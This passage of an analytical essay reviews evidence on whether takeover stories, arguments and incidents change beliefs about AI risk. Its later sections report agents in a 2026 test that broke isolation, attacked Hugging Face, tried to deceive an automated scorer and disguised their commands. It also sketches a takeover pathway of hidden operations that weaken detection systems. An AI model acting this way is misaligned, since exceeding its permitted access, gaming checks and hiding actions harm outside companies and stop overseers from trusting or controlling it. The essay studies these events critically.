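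Another limitation is that the newcomers were not sceptics. Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave estimates much like everyone else's, and the average was already about 50%. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned something that the others already knew, or heard a strong case before hearing the best replies to it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Kestin and Soares did not test whether the effect lasted.

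Alexander's results point weakly in the same direction. Readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall, but that difference could be due to chance. If arguments change minds mainly when people first hear them, that would help explain why the 2023 sceptics barely moved, since they had already heard the standard arguments and remained doubtful.

News reports can also raise people's estimates of the risk, at least for a few minutes. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more awareness of existential risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and their concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Estimates rose most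 among people given Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for AI development to be shut down. In an earlier round with 500 Americans and Dutch people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

These changes are larger than the ones Grace and Young found, but the Observatory had no placebo, and someone who has just watched a report about AI and extinction can easily guess what interests the researchers. The videos' advantage is intriguing for anyone who hopes that films will persuade people, but these videos were mostly interviews and news clips, not stories.

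Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for fears that humans might lose control of AI, the measure closest to takeover.

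Hou and colleagues worded the question about society the same way in both surveys, so the change in answers to it is fairly convincing. To avoid repetition, they used different questions about safety testing and loss of control in each survey, so a harder or more alarming question in the second could create a change or hide one.

Another 718 people in the same experiment read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used words normally reserved for people, such as "think" and "decide". These words made little or no difference to readers' views. This is a reason to doubt that humanlike language alone makes readers more afraid, although turning an AI into a character in a story involves much more than using such words.

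### Priorities and action

Richards and colleagues worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate problems or a benefit. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and apocalyptic headlines did not reduce their concern about immediate risks.

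This is good evidence that an individual can worry about both long-term and present AI risks. It is less relevant to governments, because legislators busy with superintelligence might neglect biased hiring software even if every voter remains concerned about both. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

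People can also take a danger seriously without giving it much priority. At Harvard, 93% of the audience agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. But respondents could call this a priority without having to say what should rank below it.

In polls cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But the paper also draws on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The survey was by the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation.

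Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for messages that might lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, though existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

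The method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them well but can't show how many people each one would persuade to act. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed. The result gives campaigners who want signatures a reason to talk about jobs, but it provides very little evidence about whether takeover stories improve people's understanding.

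One of the messages told a one-sentence story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real. The message performed so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme, but a long scenario has far more room to make events believable. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to most people because they have little intuition for exponential growth. They may be right, but they didn't test this. They also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a story that mobilised the public, and argue that it worked because many viewers knew about bombed cities from experience or from school. If so, we shouldn't expect a film about AI takeover to have the same effect.

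Putting an early date on the danger may not make people act either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups each read a different date, 2026, 2030 or 2060, for the arrival of AI able to replace workers in many professions, and a fourth group read no date. Giving a date made people slightly more worried about unemployment on average, but only the 2060 date had a statistically significant effect on its own. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies hardly changed.

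Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than the earlier dates. Their experiment was about jobs and took place before much of the recent progress in AI, so readers might react differently now. It still suggests that giving a takeover story a date like 2027 to create urgency is risky, because readers who find the date absurd may stop reading.

### Stories compared with arguments

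The nearest thing to a trial of stories against arguments is a small experiment with AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly machine learning researchers, and got 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field randomly gave each of them one of four passages:

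- an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a warning about several new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as a baseline because it didn't mention existential risk

Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but neither this change nor the differences between passages were statistically significant. They rated Russell's argument the most plausible and convincing of the four. One participant complained that the passage they read contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

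Field suggests that the experts were defending settled views of the world. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people got past the reading, so each passage had about 22 readers, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for the scenario or the argument. The passages also differed in subject, author and reputation, not just form. And Aschenbrenner's scenario isn't a takeover story, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether takeover scenarios help.

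In the same survey, experts who knew more AI safety terms were more concerned, and Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same correlation, so experiments are needed to separate the two explanations. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear passage by Russell should have made a noticeable difference to people new to the ideas, although a few minutes of reading is not a fair test of what knowing the whole literature would do.

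An informal experiment with 42 members of a LessWrong chat group randomly assigned about half of them to imagine being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. The scenario did not involve AI taking control. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. The scenario may have led people to expect more cooperation, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

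Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". In a 2000 study of stories that weren't about AI takeover, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's and noticed fewer parts of it that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. An absorbing takeover story might therefore persuade readers partly by making them less critical. That would be useful to a campaigner, but it would be a poor way to help people estimate the risk accurately.

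Absorption also depends on readers accepting the details. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two studies in which AI produced personalised simulations of long-term policy risks. The simulations made the risks feel close but affected attitudes less reliably. Some participants objected to particular details. One thought a 14-month wait for medical care was unrealistic in any scenario, and others believed the wait but not the cause the simulation gave for it. Readers of takeover stories have to accept much stranger things than a long wait for care. The studies of imagination discussed earlier suggest that a reader who can't picture an event may come to think it less likely.

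So a takeover story could plausibly do better or worse than an argument. A researcher could test this by giving one group a story, a second group an argument that makes the same claims at the same length, and a third group something unrelated to read. Participants would need to answer the "could", "would" and "fail to stop" questions separately to show which belief had changed. The sample should also include plenty of people who start below 1%, because a story that moves someone from 50% to 57% may not move a sceptic.

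The trial would have to be large. Alexander's essays raised concern by about half a point, so a story might plausibly beat an argument by only a quarter of a point. Suppose that answers typically lie about 2.5 points from the average. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group to detect the difference four times out of five is about

16 × (2.5 ÷ 0.25)^2 = 1,600

or nearly 5,000 people for all three groups. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce this number somewhat. Even Alexander's experiment, with roughly 700 people per essay, was too small to detect such a difference reliably, so his finding that the essays did equally well doesn't show that the way an author presents the case is unimportant.

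Researchers would also need to use several stories. Readers who accept every step of *AI 2027* until the robot factories may stop believing Yudkowsky and Soares's story much earlier, and researchers who used only one story could mistake its faults for faults of stories in general.

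## Demonstrations and real incidents compared with stories

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but would take real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities more seriously. A real event has an advantage over a takeover story because no author chose what happens in it.

But the median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast if there were at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields pursuing goals such as self-preservation and gaining resources, which help with almost any aim. Ume, who was concerned, thought such results were easy to produce. Gus, a sceptic, thought they would only mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. A question about cyberattacks hardly mattered to either group.

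### Surviving in the wild

The most promising question for bringing the groups together was about METR, an organisation that assesses whether advanced AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire resources effectively
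- avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild"

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. In 49 pairs, the two people could expect the answer to this question to narrow their disagreement more than the answer to any other. No other question came first for more than seven pairs. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
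|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |

A yes would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought a yes very unlikely. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if there is no such finding by 2030. A yes would narrow the gap between the medians by only about one percentage point, from 24.9 to 24, although it would reduce the ratio between them from 250 to 25.

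For some pairs a yes would widen the gap. Blake, a sceptic, would go from 0.20% to 0.22%, while Yael, who was concerned, would go from 22.9% to 30.5%. A no would lower Yael's forecast to 19.4% and leave Blake's almost unchanged. Combining their views gives a yes a probability of about 22%, so the gap they can expect is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

which is about one point less than their present gap of 22.7. If METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before.

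Members of the concerned group also disagreed about how a yes would affect their level of concern, even though the group's median didn't change. Xander would add ten points, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would be a little less worried, because revealing the behaviour by 2030 would mean evaluators were doing their job well. Riley expected both a better response from governments and less time to prepare, and couldn't say which would matter more.

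Only one sceptic, James, argued that the three abilities probably wouldn't lead to disaster. James pointed out that models might have them "only barely", and that the question didn't require a model to be loose, harm anyone or be able to improve itself. James also thought people would probably respond to a yes answer by strengthening their safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The company meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages through a shared software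 system. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

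The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others took on experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command it ran, though every example the researchers saw was small.

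Wijk and colleagues had good access, including to more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But this was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They covered events only up to 13 July and did not examine a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### How much of the crux the attack meets

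The attack is relevant to all three parts of the 2023 question but doesn't clearly satisfy any of them.

The investigators' main findings do not include agents copying themselves. The group grew because OpenAI launched more agents, some of which found the message board. To survive independently, a model would need a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and computers on which to run them. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that anyone will confirm before 2027 that the agents took any of OpenAI's weights, though only 14 people contributed (*Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed to have taken OpenAI*, 2026).

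The agents did acquire some resources: a communication channel that OpenAI hadn't authorised, information about one another's work and unauthorised access to another company's systems. But they still ran on computers that OpenAI provided and paid for, so the incident should do little to persuade someone who doubts that AI could obtain its own money and hardware.

The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but that is different from trying to stop people from switching them off. Many runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Several agents ended their own runs early after volunteering for experiments that helped the others. This is some evidence against a strong drive for individual survival, but it is less reassuring if a group can pursue an aim while its members change.

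Wijk and colleagues wanted to understand what the agents had done, not to settle the 2023 question, and it isn't clear that any evaluator has answered yes to it. SuanNi's secondhand summary of a separate METR report, in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, suggests that the answer was still no. According to that summary, agents could secretly start limited operations of their own, but these did not survive a thorough investigation.

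The attack is stronger evidence about whether AI systems could act together, which Karnofsky's argument largely assumes. Hundreds of agents with different tasks, running on several models, cooperated without being told to. But all the models came from one developer, and the agents had a common problem to solve. It would be much harder for systems built by rival companies to cooperate against people who have AI systems of their own.

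### Evidence of takeover or bad test security

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few agents to have broken out separately to steal answers. She thinks the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, in which single agents altered tests or read files they weren't supposed to see.

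Cotra is comparing how far the agents' behaviour has moved with how much further it would have to go, not estimating a 50% chance of takeover. She thinks agents would next set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They would bring newer models into the group as the company developed them, and gain control of the company as it delegated more of its work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems. In late August 2026, Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The remaining steps could take longer.

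In effect, Cotra has written a short takeover story that begins with a real event. It resembles *AI 2027*, in which the AI also gains power by staying inside the company that built it. A sceptic can accept everything Cotra found as an investigator and still doubt her account of what could follow. One reader of her post listed ways AI might seize power, such as a robot coup or a biological weapon, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another reader replied that Cotra meant that only the hidden operation would be possible by then.

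Other readers saw a more ordinary failure. One asked why OpenAI hadn't used computers with no connection to the internet or to each other. Another suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task, since hiding information and influencing an evaluator can help it do that.

These are reasonable points. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack software, some of the tasks were impossible, and the system the agents used to communicate wasn't designed to isolate users from one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give AI access only to what it needs would have applied here. The agents also did not appear to be trying to govern anyone.

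But researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security may not be enough as agents become more capable. The agents' trivial aim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it still led them to attack an outside company. People who worry about takeover have long argued that a system could seek power because power helps it complete some other task. The attack doesn't show whether a trivial aim would lead more capable agents to seek lasting control.

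People's existing views affect how they interpret such events, which Rosenberg and colleagues mention as a possible problem with their questions. When imagining a model resisting shutdown, someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture it defying a powerful government, while someone who thinks AI is safe may picture a minor case that only technically counts. The July attack is less ambiguous than an imagined event because there are records of what the agents did, but people can still disagree about which parts were due to the unusual test.

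An incident also raises the probability of a takeover story by turning some of its steps into facts. The ten-step story discussed earlier, with a 0.8 chance at each step, had a chance of about 11%. Once four of its steps have happened, the chance of the remaining six is

0.8^6 ≈ 26%

The increase is smaller for a reader who already expected those four steps. A sceptic who thought AI agents would cheat and cooperate, but could never survive without their developer, has learned very little about whether they could survive from what happened in July.

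### Why a warning shot can reassure

A warning shot is a harmful but limited incident that reveals a larger danger. It can make people more worried about what AI systems would do and less worried about whether anyone will stop them.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from August 2026, describes how the recent incidents made its author more hopeful that people would identify and stop a misaligned system in time. According to the author, people in AI safety have long feared that AI would go suddenly from harmless to able to cause extinction, leaving no time to react. The incidents suggested that the danger would increase more gradually, and AI companies and officials were paying attention. The author still put the chance of identifying and stopping such a system in time at only 30%.

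The essay's headline number would give the opposite impression. The author's overall estimate of the risk rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, mostly because of a change in method. The author used to reduce an initial estimate sharply to allow for possible bias, but now averages it with the superforecasters' view, giving theirs a weight of 60%. The initial estimate rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Applying the new method to the old initial estimate gives

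0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 37.5% ≈ 15.5%

so about 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the method.

Two large changes can cancel out. Suppose someone gives "could" a probability of 0.5, "would" 0.3 and "not stopped" 0.6, which multiply to a total of 9%. After an incident they raise "would" to 0.4, but the response to it leads them to lower "not stopped" to 0.45, so the total is still 9%. A survey of only the total would miss both changes.

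How reassuring an incident should be depends on what people do about it. According to the August essay, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July calling on the American government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". METR has called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. This could help show whether the behaviour came mainly from the unusual test or from something the models learned in training. So far these are mostly requests, and a company could fix the weakness that agents exploited without finding out why they exploited it.

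Cotra is less hopeful about future warnings, and isn't sure there will be another this clear before it is too late. The agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and she thinks later groups could hide better. Companies might also mask such problems without fixing them. If she is right, several years without a visible incident would also be ambiguous, because agents could have become either safer or better at hiding.

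### Forecasts before and after the attack

To measure whether the attack on Hugging Face changed forecasts, researchers would need to ask people the same questions before and after it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. But the survey in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* was about the benefits of AI and closed on 7 July, four days before the attack began, so it can't show whether the attack changed expert or public opinion.

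The panel had already begun to expect AI to matter more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means as important as electricity and 9 means as important as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale measures the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad, and most people in both groups thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

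Expected dates can also change a risk estimate without any change of mind about how dangerous AI is. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Take someone who holds both views and, for simplicity, considers only these two speeds. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall estimate is

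0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

and if they raise that chance to 50%, it becomes 6%. They have become more worried only because they expect AI to improve faster. To find out whether people have changed their minds about takeover, a survey would have to hold the speed of progress fixed, and ask about control rather than deaths.

The panel already expected serious incidents. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters thought such events would lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. Those forecasters could see an incident much worse than July's without raising their estimates of catastrophe, because they had already allowed for both the harm and the response.

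Past accuracy doesn't yet favour either side. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's forecasts that came due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. A later panel, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also underestimated progress. Its median expert expected the best score on a difficult programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

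These errors are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the panels did, which matters for sceptics whose low forecasts depend on slow progress. They are much weaker evidence about what AI will do once it is powerful. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to know by 2030 which group in the 2023 study made better short-term predictions, but it leaves open how much people should then trust that group's view of the risk by 2100.
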